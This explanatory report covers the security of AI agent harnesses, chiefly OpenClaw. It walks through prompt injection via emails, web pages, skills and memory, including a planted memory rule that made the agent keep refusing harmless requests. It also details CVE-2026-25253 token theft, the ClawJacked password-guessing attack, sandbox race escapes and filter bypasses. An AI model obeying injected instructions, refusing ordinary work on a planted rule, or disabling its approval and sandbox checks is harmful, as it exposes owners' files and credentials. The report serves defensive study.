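# Security of AI agent harnesses: remote code execution, exposed instances and malicious packages

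## What an agent harness is and how attackers get into it

An agent harness is the program around a language model that gives it tools, memory, credentials and permission to act. On its own, the model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a file or send an email. When the model's output contains a request to run a command, the harness runs the command and passes the result back to the model. Some harnesses are coding agents that work inside a programmer's project, and others are personal assistants that work through a messaging app and manage someone's inbox and calendar. Both kinds spread quickly in 2025 and 2026, and attackers and security researchers soon found ways to take control of them.

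The best-known personal harness is OpenClaw, written by the Austrian software developer Peter Steinberger. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) dates its public release to November 2025. It was first called Clawdbot, then Moltbot for a few days, and took its present name at the end of January 2026, the month in which it became famous. It gained more than 85,000 GitHub stars (users' bookmarks on the site that hosts the code) in about a week, according to *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis*, an article from the security vendor Palo Alto Networks. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) puts the total above 250,000 within four months of launch. Stars measure attention, so they can't show how many people run the program. In February 2026 Steinberger joined OpenAI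 and announced that a foundation would take over the project, which stayed open source.

### One request through OpenClaw

Suppose the owner writes on WhatsApp: "Find the plumber's invoice in my mail and forward it to my accountant."

The message first reaches the gateway, OpenClaw's long-running central process. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, one gateway per machine holds the connections to WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and other chat services, and the owner's control programs (a Mac app, a web page, a command line) also connect to it. The gateway checks who sent the message. By default, according to OpenClaw's *Security*, a stranger who writes on most chat channels receives a pairing code, and the gateway does not process the message until the owner approves the code.

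Next the gateway builds a prompt. According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, the prompt combines base instructions, the skills the owner has installed (described below) and context files from the agent's working folder. Memory, which also comes in at this point, consists of plain text files: one for lasting facts, an optional one for the owner's preferences, and dated daily notes. OpenClaw's developers stress that "there is no hidden state" beyond what is on disk. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* explains that the agent also reads a file called SOUL.md, which sets out its personality and values, at the start of every session. All of this goes into the same stream of text as the owner's message.

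The gateway sends the prompt to a model, typically on the servers of a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The model replies with a request to use a tool, in this case a mailbox search. The harness checks that the request has the right form, runs the search and adds the result to the conversation. The model reads the result and requests the next tool, which forwards the email. The cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer, which the gateway delivers to WhatsApp. Because the harness checks only the form of a request, a well-formed command to delete a folder also passes.

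The gateway holds the credentials, mostly in files under a single folder in the owner's home directory. According to OpenClaw's security documentation, these files include the WhatsApp login and the keys for the model providers. Many of the credentials are access tokens, which are secret strings that prove to a service that the sender may give it orders. For example, anyone who holds a Telegram bot's token can send messages as that bot without a password. The gateway also has its own access token, which the setup program generates and which control programs must present when they connect. That token matters more than the others because its holder can direct the agent that uses the others.

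Approval prompts let the owner review a command the model requests before it runs. The owner can set OpenClaw to refuse all commands, allow only those on a list, or stop and ask. By default, according to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, commands run on the owner's machine without being checked against a list and without asking the owner. The developers call this default "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself", on the assumption that each gateway serves one trusted owner. Telling the agent to remember "always ask me before deleting anything" doesn't enforce approval, because the agent only saves the instruction to a memory file for the model to read.

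The sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach, is also optional. OpenClaw runs the agent's tools directly on the machine unless the owner turns the sandbox on, in which case they run in a container that by default has no network access and uses a separate working folder. Even then, according to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, the gateway, which holds the credentials, runs outside the sandbox, as do any tools the owner has explicitly allowed to run outside it.

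The invoice example also involves a danger that no setting removes, because the model has to read emails to find the invoice, and strangers wrote some of them. Those emails could contain a prompt injection, which is text that an agent reads as data but follows as an instruction. For example, a line in white type might tell the assistant to forward the last ten messages to another address. The model receives the owner's request and the stranger's line as one sequence of words and cannot reliably tell which has authority. In *Taming OpenClaw*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put an instruction into a web page and had OpenClaw fetch the page. OpenClaw returned the string they had chosen instead of the answer to the user's task. They also planted a made-up rule in the agent's memory, and the agent kept refusing harmless requests in later sessions.

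Those staged demonstrations show that the attack can work, but not how often it does. Zheng and colleagues cite an experiment in which Tan and colleagues planted backdoors in the agent's working folder over several steps. These attempts succeeded 95.5% of the time against models that had resisted one-shot injections. The reason given is that existing defences do not track where the content of a sensitive file came from. Once an attacker's text is in the agent's own files, it looks like any other note. OpenClaw's developers write that prompt injection "is not solved" and advise owners to rely on hard limits such as tool restrictions and sandboxing.

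### Skills and MCP servers

Harnesses come with some tools built in and get the rest from add-ons. One kind of add-on, a skill, is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, for doing a task. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only a file named SKILL.md, which holds a short description and the instructions; scripts, reference documents and templates are optional. The description helps the agent decide when the skill applies. A skill for filing expenses might explain in ordinary English how to read a receipt, which spreadsheet to open and what to put in each column, and include a script that converts currencies.

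A skill therefore differs from an ordinary code package. A package from npm, the main registry for JavaScript, contains functions that other programs call. Its behaviour follows from its code, which a scanner can at least search for known malware. A skill's central file is prose written for a model. Even a skill with no code can instruct an agent to download and run a program, and whether the agent complies depends on how the model interprets the text. Wang and colleagues point to skills containing commands, such as to ignore earlier rules, that distort the agent's choice of tools and the order of its steps.

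People publish OpenClaw skills on a public registry, ClawHub. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, describes them as packages "with broad local system access". OpenClaw's skills documentation says "Treat third-party skills as untrusted code", while its security documentation tells owners to treat skill folders as trusted code. The two are consistent because the first applies before installation and the second after it. Installation changes only the skill's location, but from then on an edit to SKILL.md can enter the prompt on the agent's next turn. Zheng and colleagues add that OpenClaw can install extensions from public marketplaces on its own, in which case perhaps nobody reads them first.

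The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. An MCP server is a program that uses this standard to offer tools to an agent. A server for a calendar service, for example, might offer one tool that lists appointments and another that creates them. The server sends the name and description of each tool to the harness, which shows them to the model. When the model requests a tool, the harness passes the call to the server, which runs it and returns the result. The server often holds the credentials for the service behind it. The model also reads the server's descriptions and results as text, so they can carry a prompt injection, just as an email can.

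Some MCP servers run remotely, but many are ordinary programs that the harness starts on the user's own computer. In the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic describes MCP servers as "separate processes that run unconstrained on the host". The sandbox that Claude Code puts around individual commands does not cover them, so a user who wants to contain them has to run all of Claude Code inside a sandbox. A malicious local MCP server can therefore read the user's files as soon as it starts, without having to trick the model.

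### Three ways in

Attackers get into a harness through a flaw in its software, an installation left open to the internet, or a malicious package that the user or the agent installs.

Attackers who exploit a software flaw usually want remote code execution (RCE), the ability to run commands of their choice on someone else's machine over a network. For example, a malformed request to a web server might start a program on it. Harnesses complicate this definition a little because people install them to run commands remotely, which is an attack only when the person giving the commands has no right to give them. An owner who texts OpenClaw from a train to run a script at home is using the product as intended, and its developers use the term "remote code execution" for the feature that lets a gateway run commands on a paired Mac.

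A CVE is a public identifier for one known software vulnerability. CVE-2026-25253, for instance, is the flaw that could give an attacker an OpenClaw gateway's access token after one click on a crafted link. CVSS is a standard formula that scores a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10. Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in a widely used Java logging library, scored 10. The basic score depends on how the attacker gets in (over a network or only at the keyboard, with or without a login, with or without a click from the victim) and on how much they can then read, change or shut down. It does not depend on how many people run the software or whether anyone has attacked it.

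An exposed instance is an installation that anyone on the public internet can reach, whether or not it asks for a login. Its software may have no flaws. By default, OpenClaw's gateway accepts connections only from the same machine when it runs on an ordinary computer, but its container images, ready-made bundles that people often use on rented servers, also accept them from other machines. The developers tell owners to pair these images with a login. Owners also open the gateway on purpose, to use it from elsewhere. An outsider needs a token or a flaw to get past a working login, but if there is no login, they can give orders like the owner. According to Zheng and colleagues, the journalist Brian Krebs reported in March 2026 that hundreds of OpenClaw administration pages were open to the internet and leaking configuration files that contained keys and tokens.

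The remaining way in is a supply-chain attack, in which the victim installs malicious code that comes through software or a supplier they already trust. In early 2026, an attacker used stolen npm credentials from the maintainer of Axios, a popular JavaScript library, to publish a version that downloaded a remote-control program during installation. Zheng and colleagues report that the malicious release also affected OpenClaw deployments. Skills and MCP servers can carry the same kind of attack, and an early campaign known as ClawHavoc used malicious skills on ClawHub. Logins and firewalls offer little protection because the owner or the agent downloads the package from inside the system.

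Prompt injection can play a part in all three. Injected instructions can trigger a flaw in the harness, a stranger can type instructions into an open installation, and a malicious skill consists largely of instructions. Deng and colleagues classify attackers differently, distinguishing those who plant content, those who poison the supply chain and malicious users of a shared system. They assume that the core of the agent is sound and that nobody gets past its authentication. These assumptions are a reasonable way to isolate the problems peculiar to language models, but they exclude stolen gateway tokens and missing logins, which are among the simplest routes to control.

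### What the attacker inherits

However attackers get in, they end up acting as the harness, or as a program running next to it under the same user account, so they can do whatever it could do. The damage therefore depends on what the harness can access, even when the CVE, the CVSS score and the attacker's effort are the same. If the harness runs on an old laptop with its own email account and no personal files, the owner loses an email account. If it runs on a work computer with a logged-in browser, the company's cloud keys and permission to run any command, the company may lose its servers.

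The limits on a harness stop different attackers. OpenClaw's built-in tool for changing its own configuration cannot rewrite the approval settings, so a model manipulated by prompt injection cannot use that tool to turn them off. However, OpenClaw treats anyone with the gateway's access token as a trusted operator, so an attacker who has the token can change the approval settings remotely. The sandbox restricts the agent's tools, but it does not contain flaws in the gateway or plugins, which are add-ons that run inside the gateway process. Running the harness under a separate user account or on a separate machine, with separate credentials, still helps after the gateway is compromised, because the operating system enforces that boundary. OpenClaw's developers recommend this arrangement for an agent shared by a company team, and they warn against signing such an agent in to personal accounts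 or password managers.

Zheng and colleagues describe a mismatch in OpenClaw between high privileges and weak protection. This is slightly too harsh, since OpenClaw has approval prompts, tool restrictions and a sandbox, although owners who leave the prompts and sandbox off get no benefit from them. Part of the problem would remain even with better defaults, because an owner who wants the assistant to find an invoice in their mail has to grant it access that an attacker would want. Misuse of that access is also hard to spot afterwards because, as Zheng and colleagues note, commands that arrive through the harness's legitimate channels look like normal operations in the logs.

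## The OpenClaw link that gave attackers control: CVE-2026-25253

In January 2026, an OpenClaw owner could lose control of their computer by opening a web page. Code on the page made the owner's browser send out the gateway's access token, then used the token to switch off safety settings and run commands. The attack worked even on gateways that accepted connections only from their own machine, because the owner's browser runs on that machine too. Two security companies, depthfirst and Ethiack, independently found the flaw, now numbered CVE-2026-25253, which came from a few ordinary convenience features that were dangerous in combination.

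### How the link took the token

Owners manage OpenClaw through the Control UI, a web page that the gateway serves. There they can chat with the agent, install skills and edit the configuration. The page connects to the gateway over a WebSocket, a two-way connection that stays open, and sends the gateway's access token when it connects. In January 2026, the page kept that token in the browser's storage so the owner did not have to enter it on every visit.

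depthfirst sells software that searches code for flaws. In depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026), the company explains how its scanner followed a gateway address through three files of the control page's code:

1. The page read a gateway address from the link that opened it and saved that address over the old one.
2. It then connected to the saved address at once, without asking.
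3. As part of connecting, it sent the stored access token.

Each step has a legitimate use. An owner whose gateway runs on a rented server might want a bookmark that fills in the address and a page that remembers it. Connecting on load saves pressing a button. The page has to send the token at some point so that the gateway can authenticate the owner. A programmer who reviewed any one of the three files would probably have approved it, and depthfirst calls each operation safe in isolation.

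Together they let whoever wrote the link choose where the token went. If the link contained the address of an attacker's server, the page sent the owner's token there with its opening request, so the server did not need to imitate a gateway.

OpenClaw's control page did not tie the saved token to the gateway it belonged to, and sent it to whatever address was in the settings. Browsers prevent this with cookies, the small files that keep people logged in to websites, by returning a cookie only to the site that set it or to related addresses that site has named. The attack needed a browser in which the owner had already logged in to the control page, because the token had to be saved there. According to GitHub's *GHSA-G8P2-7WF7-98MQ* (2026), a copy of the OpenClaw developers' own advisory, every installation with such a login was vulnerable.

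### From a token to the whole computer

The simplest attack works on a gateway that is open to the internet. When the owner clicks the link, the attacker receives the token and uses it to connect to the gateway from their own computer. They can then read the owner's messages or take the key to a payment account, depending on what the owner has connected. depthfirst noted that this version could not reach a gateway running only on the owner's machine, get past the approval prompts or the sandbox, or let the attacker run arbitrary commands, but depthfirst's researcher then found a way around each limit.

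Most owners run the gateway locally, where it listens only on the loopback address, which a computer uses to connect to itself. Even with a valid token, an attacker on another machine can't connect to the gateway directly. But the owner's browser can, and it runs code from every website the owner visits.

Browsers normally use the same-origin policy to keep that code away from other sites. An origin is the protocol, host name and port at the start of a web address, so a news site and a gateway on the reader's computer have different origins. Under the policy, a script from the news site cannot read the gateway's replies unless the gateway allows it. *Your Browser Is a Backdoor to Your AI Agent* (Luz, 2026) points out that without this rule, any page could silently send requests to a visitor's bank or email and read the responses.

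The same-origin policy does not apply to WebSocket connections. A script can open one to any address the browser can reach, including the loopback address, and read the replies. The browser adds an Origin header, which names the site the script came from and which the script cannot change. The server has to check this header and refuse connections from sites it does not know, but OpenClaw's gateway accepted connections from any site.

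This made cross-site WebSocket hijacking possible, in which a page on one site uses the visitor's browser to open a WebSocket to a different service and send it commands. In the classic form of the attack, the browser automatically attaches the victim's login cookie. depthfirst's page instead presented the token it had just stolen. Both the stolen token and the attacker's commands to the gateway passed through the victim's browser.

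An origin check would have stopped this second half of the attack, but not the theft of the token. It would also have done little to protect a gateway open to the internet, because an attacker connecting with their own program instead of a victim's browser can write anything in the Origin header.

The remaining defenses were the approval prompts and the sandbox, and anyone holding the token could change both over the same connection. depthfirst's script sent one request that turned off the prompts and another that made commands run directly on the machine instead of in the container, so it did not need a flaw in the sandbox.

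These safeguards are meant to restrict the agent, and the gateway treated anyone with the token as the owner. depthfirst writes that the prompts were on by default, while OpenClaw's documentation on approvals describes the opposite default, but the difference hardly matters for this attack. MITRE (2026), the US non-profit that runs the CVE system, lists altering an agent's settings among the techniques that came up often in its OpenClaw investigations, along with prompt injection and misuse of the agent's tools.

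The attacker could then easily run commands, because OpenClaw offers this as a feature to anyone with the right token. In many other programs, an attacker would first have to corrupt memory or smuggle code into a data field. depthfirst's script sent a command directly, and its harmless test wrote a single word to a temporary file. Ethiack's version sent the agent a chat message asking it to run the command. According to depthfirst, the whole chain took milliseconds once the page had loaded, and the victim did not have to type or approve anything.

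### Why the score is 8.8

MITRE's official record, *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), gives the flaw a CVSS score of 8.8 out of 10, rated "high". It also gives the vector, which contains the codes needed to recalculate the score. CVSS version 3.1 assigns a fixed weight to each code except the one for scope, which determines which formula is used.

| Code | Meaning for this flaw | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| AV:N | The attack works over a network | 0.85 |
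| AC:L | It needs no unusual conditions | 0.77 |
| PR:N | The attacker needs no account beforehand | 0.85 |
| UI:R | The victim has to do something, here open a page | 0.62 |
| S:U | The damage stays within the system that has the flaw | none |
| C:H | The attacker can read everything | 0.56 |
| I:H | The attacker can change everything | 0.56 |
| A:H | The attacker can shut everything down | 0.56 |

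The last three weights give the impact part of the score:

6.42 × (1 − (1 − 0.56)³) = 6.42 × 0.9148 = 5.87

The first four give the exploitability part, which measures how easy the attack is:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.84

The sum is 8.71, and CVSS always rounds up to the next tenth, so the score is 8.8. The formula rounds only after adding the two parts, which is why the score differs from the 8.7 you get by adding the rounded values in the record, 5.9 and 2.8.

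If the attack had required no action from the victim, the user-interaction weight would have been 0.85 instead of 0.62. Exploitability would then have been 3.89 and the score 9.8, in the "critical" band that starts at 9.0. The score is "high" rather than "critical" only because the victim must visit one web page, which is a small obstacle when the victim browses the web all day on the machine that runs the gateway.

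The scope code is more debatable. MITRE treated the damage as confined to OpenClaw, although the attacker ends up running commands on the host computer. Counting the host as a separate system would have raised the score to 9.6.

### Two finders and a fix in stages

Ethiack sells an AI tool, Hackian, that attacks its customers' systems to find their weak points. *One-click RCE on OpenClaw in under 2 hours* (Branquinho, 2026) describes how the company set up an OpenClaw gateway and gave Hackian only its web address. Hackian downloaded the control page's code, along with files that let it rebuild the readable original, and found that a link could change the gateway address and cause the page to send the token to the new address. It started at 13:21 UTC on 26 January and confirmed the flaw at 15:05. The timing is Ethiack's account of its own product, but the finding has outside support, since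 Snyk's *Credential Exposure Affecting openclaw package* (2026) credits both André Baptista of Ethiack and Mav Levin of depthfirst.

Ethiack reported the flaw to OpenClaw that evening and proposed a code change the next day. The developers had added a fix to the main codebase by the evening of 28 January. They released it to users in version 2026.1.29 on 30 January, according to The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026). Branquinho's article, which links to working attack code, is dated 29 January, so the details may have been public for some hours before the release. depthfirst published its account on 1 February, and the CVE record appeared the same day.

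OpenClaw released a narrow fix four days after the report, which is quick for any project. The control page now asks the owner to confirm before it connects to a new gateway address from a link. Attackers can no longer steal the token silently, but an owner who clicks "confirm" without reading the address still sends the token to the attacker.

SonicWall's *From Token Theft to Full System Takeover* compares the versions and finds that 2026.1.29 added only the confirmation prompt, while later updates added checks on the Origin header. Until an owner installed one of those updates, a web page that had obtained the token some other way could still use it against a local gateway. The code change that added the check, titled *fix: harden control ui framing + ws origin*, also made the control UI ignore a new gateway address when another site had embedded it in a frame. Otherwise, an attacker could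 have hidden the confirmation button under something the owner wanted to click.

The developers later changed how the browser stores the token. GitLab's March advisory, *GHSA-rchv-x836-w7xp* (2026), records that OpenClaw's Mac app had been putting the token in the control page's web address, and that the page then copied it into persistent browser storage. According to OpenClaw's *Control UI*, the page now keeps a token only for the current browser tab and the selected gateway address. Tying the token to an address removes the assumption that made the January attack possible.

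Installing an update does not cancel a stolen token. depthfirst therefore advised owners who suspected a leak to replace their tokens as well, and the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026) gave the same advice to anyone who had visited untrusted sites while running a vulnerable version.

### Whether attackers used it

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) assessed the flaw on 3 February 2026 and recorded only a proof of concept, meaning that attack code was public but CISA knew of no real attacks. It also judged that attackers could not fully automate the attack, but that success would give them total control. A copy of the record from October 2026 has the same entry with the same February date, so it is poor evidence of what happened in the eight months between.

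Other sources suggest that attackers have exploited the flaw, but give little evidence. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) reports that VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited ones on 19 February, but describes no attack. It also lists eleven public items under "exploits" and marks four of them as working attack code. VPNCentral's *Hacking Groups Target OpenClaw AI Framework in Mass Attacks* mentions the flaw in its coverage of more than 30,000 compromised installations, but describes attackers getting in through administration pages that have no login.

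Attackers did target gateways directly. SecurityBrief Asia reports that Pillar Security set up a honeypot, a decoy that imitated an OpenClaw gateway, and that within minutes or hours attackers were sending it commands in the gateway's own protocol. They did not need a link because the decoy was reachable from the internet. Such a honeypot could not have detected the link attack, because it waits for connections and never browses the web.

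None of these accounts identifies a person who lost a token to a crafted link. At most, they support the claims that the attack was easy to carry out and that somebody may have done so. EPSS is a statistical model that estimates the chance that a given flaw will be attacked in the next 30 days. Its estimate for this flaw rose from 0.09% in Exploit Intel's listing to 24% in October.

### ClawJacked: guessing the password from a web page

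A script on a web page could bypass the origin check that OpenClaw added after January by identifying itself as the command-line tool. The gateway relied on each program to report its own type, and it applied the check only to connections that identified themselves as the control page or the web chat. Checking which website a connection came from seemed pointless for command-line tools and phone apps, because they do not run in a browser.

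Oasis Security, which sells access controls for AI agents, used this gap in an attack it named ClawJacked. The company's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026), published on 26 February, describes a developer who visits a malicious website while a password-protected gateway runs on their laptop. A script on the site guesses the password, so the attacker doesn't need a stolen token.

After ten failed password guesses within a minute, the gateway locked out the source for five minutes. However, this limit did not apply to connections from the same machine, and the gateway did not log failed guesses from them. Luz, who led the research, measured more than 300 guesses a second from a script in a browser. At that rate, trying a list of 10,000 common passwords takes about half a minute. Under the limit, it would take more than three days, and the malicious page would have to stay open the whole time.

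Even after a correct guess, a new device normally needs the owner's approval, but the gateway approved devices on its own machine automatically, without notifying the owner. The script could then give the agent orders, read its logs and change its configuration.

The gateway used a connection's network address to decide whether it was local, and wrongly treated local connections as coming from the owner or a program the owner had chosen. The browser was on the owner's laptop, but browsers routinely run code written by strangers. As Luz notes, a browser's connections look the same at the network level as those from the owner's own tools. Because the address identifies the computer but not who wrote the code, it is a poor reason to waive a limit on guesses or an approval step.

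Oasis Security and OpenClaw's developers disagreed about how serious this flaw was. Oasis wrote that any website could take over an agent with no user interaction, and that a password chosen by a human "doesn't stand a chance". In their advisory, reproduced in GitHub's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026), the developers called the flaw "serious, but conditional" because the attack works only if the owner uses a password instead of a token, opens the malicious page, and has picked a password that the script can guess in a feasible time.

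The developers have the stronger argument. OpenClaw's setup program generates a long random token by default, and 300 guesses a second is far too slow to find that or a long random password. But if the owner chose a common password, the result is as bad as Oasis Security describes.

ClawJacked (CVE-2026-32025) has the same impact score as the January flaw, 5.9, but its exploitability score is 1.6 instead of 2.8 because the attacker must guess a password. Its total is 7.5. Some press reports, including Hackread's *ClawJacked Vulnerability in OpenClaw Lets Websites Hijack AI Agents*, mistakenly gave it the January flaw's number, so some counts and claims filed under CVE-2026-25253 are about ClawJacked.

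OpenClaw's developers released a fix, version 2026.2.25, within a day of the report. The gateway now checks the origin of direct browser connections, whatever type of program they claim to be. It also limits password guesses from web pages, even on the same machine, and no longer silently approves a browser script that poses as another kind of program. OpenClaw's documentation still describes automatic approval when an owner opens the control page on the gateway's own machine. The origin check, at least in its first version, also accepts pages from any other web server on that machine, which programmers need for testing.

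Browser makers have closed part of the gap. In October 2025 Chrome began asking for permission before a public website could send requests to a visitor's own machine, but the rule did not cover WebSockets. According to Luz, in early 2026 a page could still open a WebSocket to a local gateway without a prompt in Chrome, Edge and most Firefox set-ups, while Safari blocked the attempt from encrypted pages. Chromium then extended the permission to WebSockets (*Intent to Ship*, 2026), and Visualware (2026), a maker of network-testing software, confirms that Chrome 147 enforced it by April. Mozilla made the same change in Firefox 154, according to its *Enable LNA Restrictions for Websockets*.

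These versions ask the visitor for permission before letting a website attempt ClawJacked or the second half of depthfirst's attack. The permission does not cover the January token theft, because that connection went in the opposite direction, from a control page on the owner's machine to a server on the public internet.

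## OpenClaw's later flaws and the dispute over what counts as one

Between 10 January and 30 April 2026, OpenClaw's developers received 1,309 security reports, or about twelve a day. Steinberger gives this figure in OpenClaw's *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public* and argues that most of the reports were wrong. Some described flaws that, like ClawJacked, bypass a limit OpenClaw claims to enforce. Others treated an agent's ability to run commands as a flaw, although people install OpenClaw for that ability. The hardest reports to classify concern behaviour that is dangerous but intended, documented and switched on by default.

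### Claw Chain

Cyera, a data-security company, reported four flaws in OpenClaw on 22 April. The developers accepted all four, and they merged fixes the next day. Cyera's *Four New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities* explains the flaws; a shorter announcement, *Claw Chain* (2026), followed on 15 May. An attacker who already has some influence over the agent, for example through a prompt injection or a malicious plugin, can use any of the four to extend the attack.

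Two of the flaws were in OpenShell, one of several sandboxes an owner can choose. Before writing a file, OpenShell has to make sure that the file is in a folder the sandbox may use. In the flaw numbered CVE-2026-44112, an attacker could act between the check and the write:

1. OpenShell confirmed that the file's path was inside the permitted folder.
2. The attacker's code, running in the sandbox, replaced the file with a symbolic link, which redirects to another location, in this case outside the folder.
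3. OpenShell wrote to the path it had just approved, followed the link and changed a file outside the sandbox.

The check was correct when it ran, but it covered only a name, and the attacker then changed what that name pointed to. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use race. An attacker who wins it can alter OpenClaw's configuration or plant a script that runs later. CVE-2026-44113 is the same race in file reads, so it exposes passwords and keys outside the sandbox. The fix makes OpenShell keep using the file it has already opened instead of looking up the name again, so a later swap has no effect.

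CVE-2026-44115 affected owners who limited the agent to a list of approved commands. OpenClaw checked the text of each command before passing it to the shell, the program that interprets commands. But the shell can change a command before running it by replacing the name of an environment variable (a named value that a program inherits when it starts) with the value itself, and people often keep API keys in these variables. OpenClaw's filter blocked several risky patterns but missed variables in a heredoc, a block of text supplied along with a command. The shell fills in those variables unless the marker that opens the block is quoted. A command could therefore pass the filter and print a key when it ran.

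Many other reports involve the same weakness. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorts 470 advisories from 31 January to 15 April by the part of the program they concern, and 77 concern the checks on commands. Those checks depend on the text of a command showing what it will do. An attacker can defeat them in several ways, and fixing one does not prevent the others. The attacker can split a command across lines that the shell rejoins, abbreviate an option in a way the tool still accepts, or call an approved program that contains many others.

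The remaining flaw, CVE-2026-44118, was in the local connection through which OpenClaw offers tools over MCP. Each request carried an access token and a separate label stating whether the sender was the owner. OpenClaw checked the token but accepted the label without verifying it. A program with a valid token could therefore label itself the owner and gain control of the gateway's configuration and scheduled tasks. ClawJacked exploited the same kind of misplaced trust. OpenClaw now issues the tokens itself and no longer relies on a label the sender controls.

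The "Claw Chain" flaws are less closely linked than the name suggests, according to Cyera's technical account. Attackers who have code running in the OpenShell sandbox can immediately use both race conditions and the false owner label, in any order. The leak through environment variables is a separate route that exists only where the owner uses a list of approved commands.

These conditions limited the number of people at risk. According to OpenClaw's documentation from May, OpenShell requires a plugin, so the races affected only owners who had turned on the optional sandbox and chosen OpenShell. Cyera published counts of internet-reachable OpenClaw servers with its findings, but these do not show how many used OpenShell.

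Published severity ratings also vary. Cyera gives the write race a CVSS score of 9.6 (critical), while The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Flaws* (2026) lists both 9.6 and 6.3 (medium). For the read race, VPN Central's *OpenClaw Chain Vulnerabilities Expose Public AI Agent Servers to Attack* reports a rating of "high" from Cyera and "moderate" in GitHub's data. The higher ratings reflect how much an attacker gains by escaping the sandbox. They are a weaker guide to how likely an escape is, because the attacker must first get code into the sandbox and then get the timing right.

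### The Trail of Bits audit

A broader audit that summer found more mistakes of this sort. Trail of Bits, a security consultancy, examined OpenClaw as part of Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme to find and fix flaws in open-source software. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the programme found hundreds of bugs across 19 projects in its first week. It also warns that AI models now produce so many findings that maintainers struggle to separate real flaws from plausible false ones. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, security engineers therefore review the findings before sending them to a project, then help with patches and tests.

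OpenClaw's developers published a recap of their audit in September. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-written summary of the recap, describes a search assisted by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, followed by human review at Trail of Bits. The audit confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, of which 2 were high severity, 16 medium and 6 low. The developers fixed everything that needed action, releasing the fixes in version 2026.8.1 and in version 2026.7.33, which is for users who prefer a slower-changing release.

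One recurring cause was that permission limits got lost when a request passed through several steps. For example, if a colleague who may only read files asks an agent for a report, and that agent hands part of the work to a second agent without passing on the restriction, the second agent could change files on the colleague's behalf. In other cases OpenClaw had several internal names for the same thing, so a rule written for one name might not cover the others. Auditors also found cases where the program checked one resource or action and then used a different one, as in the OpenShell race.

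Long-running tasks caused a further problem. If an agent checks permission only when it starts a job, the job can keep running after the owner withdraws the access of the person who requested it. According to OpenClaw's current documentation, *Modes, scope, and backend*, the gateway now cancels a guest's registered background commands when the guest loses access, but some detached processes in shared environments may keep running.

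The audit was not fully independent. OpenAI runs Patch the Planet, employs Steinberger and supports OpenClaw, and OpenClaw's developers published the results. Still, the audit found 24 confirmed flaws. None was critical, which fits Steinberger's complaint that outsiders exaggerate, but by then the developers had spent months fixing the worst problems.

### What the advisory figures count

Steinberger's figures come from GitHub, where researchers report flaws privately to the developers. The developers publish an advisory if they accept a report and close the report if they do not. The middle row shows his totals minus the critical reports.

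| Reported severity | Received | Published | Closed as invalid | Share invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 109 | 14 | 95 | 87% |
| All others | 1,200 | 521 | 651 | 54% |
| Total | 1,309 | 535 | 746 | 57% |

The remaining 28 reports were presumably still open. The table supports Steinberger's claim that critical reports were the least reliable. He blames a flood of technical-sounding reports with nothing exploitable in them, and writes that "every CVE against OpenClaw is a career trophy". Reports of this kind also led the curl project, which maintains a widely used data transfer tool, to end its bug bounty in January.

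Security companies do have something to gain from reporting flaws. In February, Fort announced in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures* that his company's AI system had found 15 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw and helped fix them. The title promotes the company, but the flaws were real, so neither a commercial motive nor the use of AI is a good reason to dismiss a report.

Steinberger's figures are weakened by the fact that his own project decided which reports were invalid. Some of the 746 must have been plain mistakes, such as an attack that does not work, but others accurately described behaviour the developers consider acceptable. His examples of bad reports include "plugins execute code" and "this dangerous opt-in mode is dangerous", which are both true. Because the total combines both kinds of report, it cannot settle a dispute about what OpenClaw should be designed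 to do.

Even by the developers' own judgment, OpenClaw had 535 publishable flaws in 110 days, nearly five a day. The 470 advisories that Suwansathit and colleagues studied are consistent with that rate. About a quarter concerned the gateway's connections, and another quarter concerned the chat channels, often because OpenClaw identified senders by details that users can change. Only 11 concerned the text that the model reads, which is very few for a program so open to prompt injection. The project's rules probably explain part of this, because the developers normally reject reports that show only a prompt injection.

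Suwansathit and colleagues also show that severity ratings for single flaws can mislead. They combine flaws from three advisories, each rated moderate or high, to get from a model's tool request to running commands on the host without a login. They trace such combinations to OpenClaw's design, in which each part checks trust separately. Fixing one part can leave the others open to the same attacker.

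Automated scans raise the same question of definition for other harnesses. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites a scan of six open-source agent projects, not including OpenClaw, that produced 617 findings. The scanner rated 269 of them critical but placed only 134 in its highest confidence tier. Almost two thirds concerned tools that accept input from the model without validating it. Nian and colleagues call this the default way of building agents and regard it as a security gap. Under OpenClaw's rules, many such findings would count as vulnerabilities only with evidence that someone could get past an actual limit.

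For the same reasons, comparing OpenClaw's number of CVEs with that of LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, or Ollama, a program for running models locally, is a poor way to judge which is safest. The three do different jobs and receive different amounts of scrutiny, and their developers may define intended behaviour differently. A project that publishes every small flaw will also look worse than one that fixes them quietly.

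### One trusted person per agent

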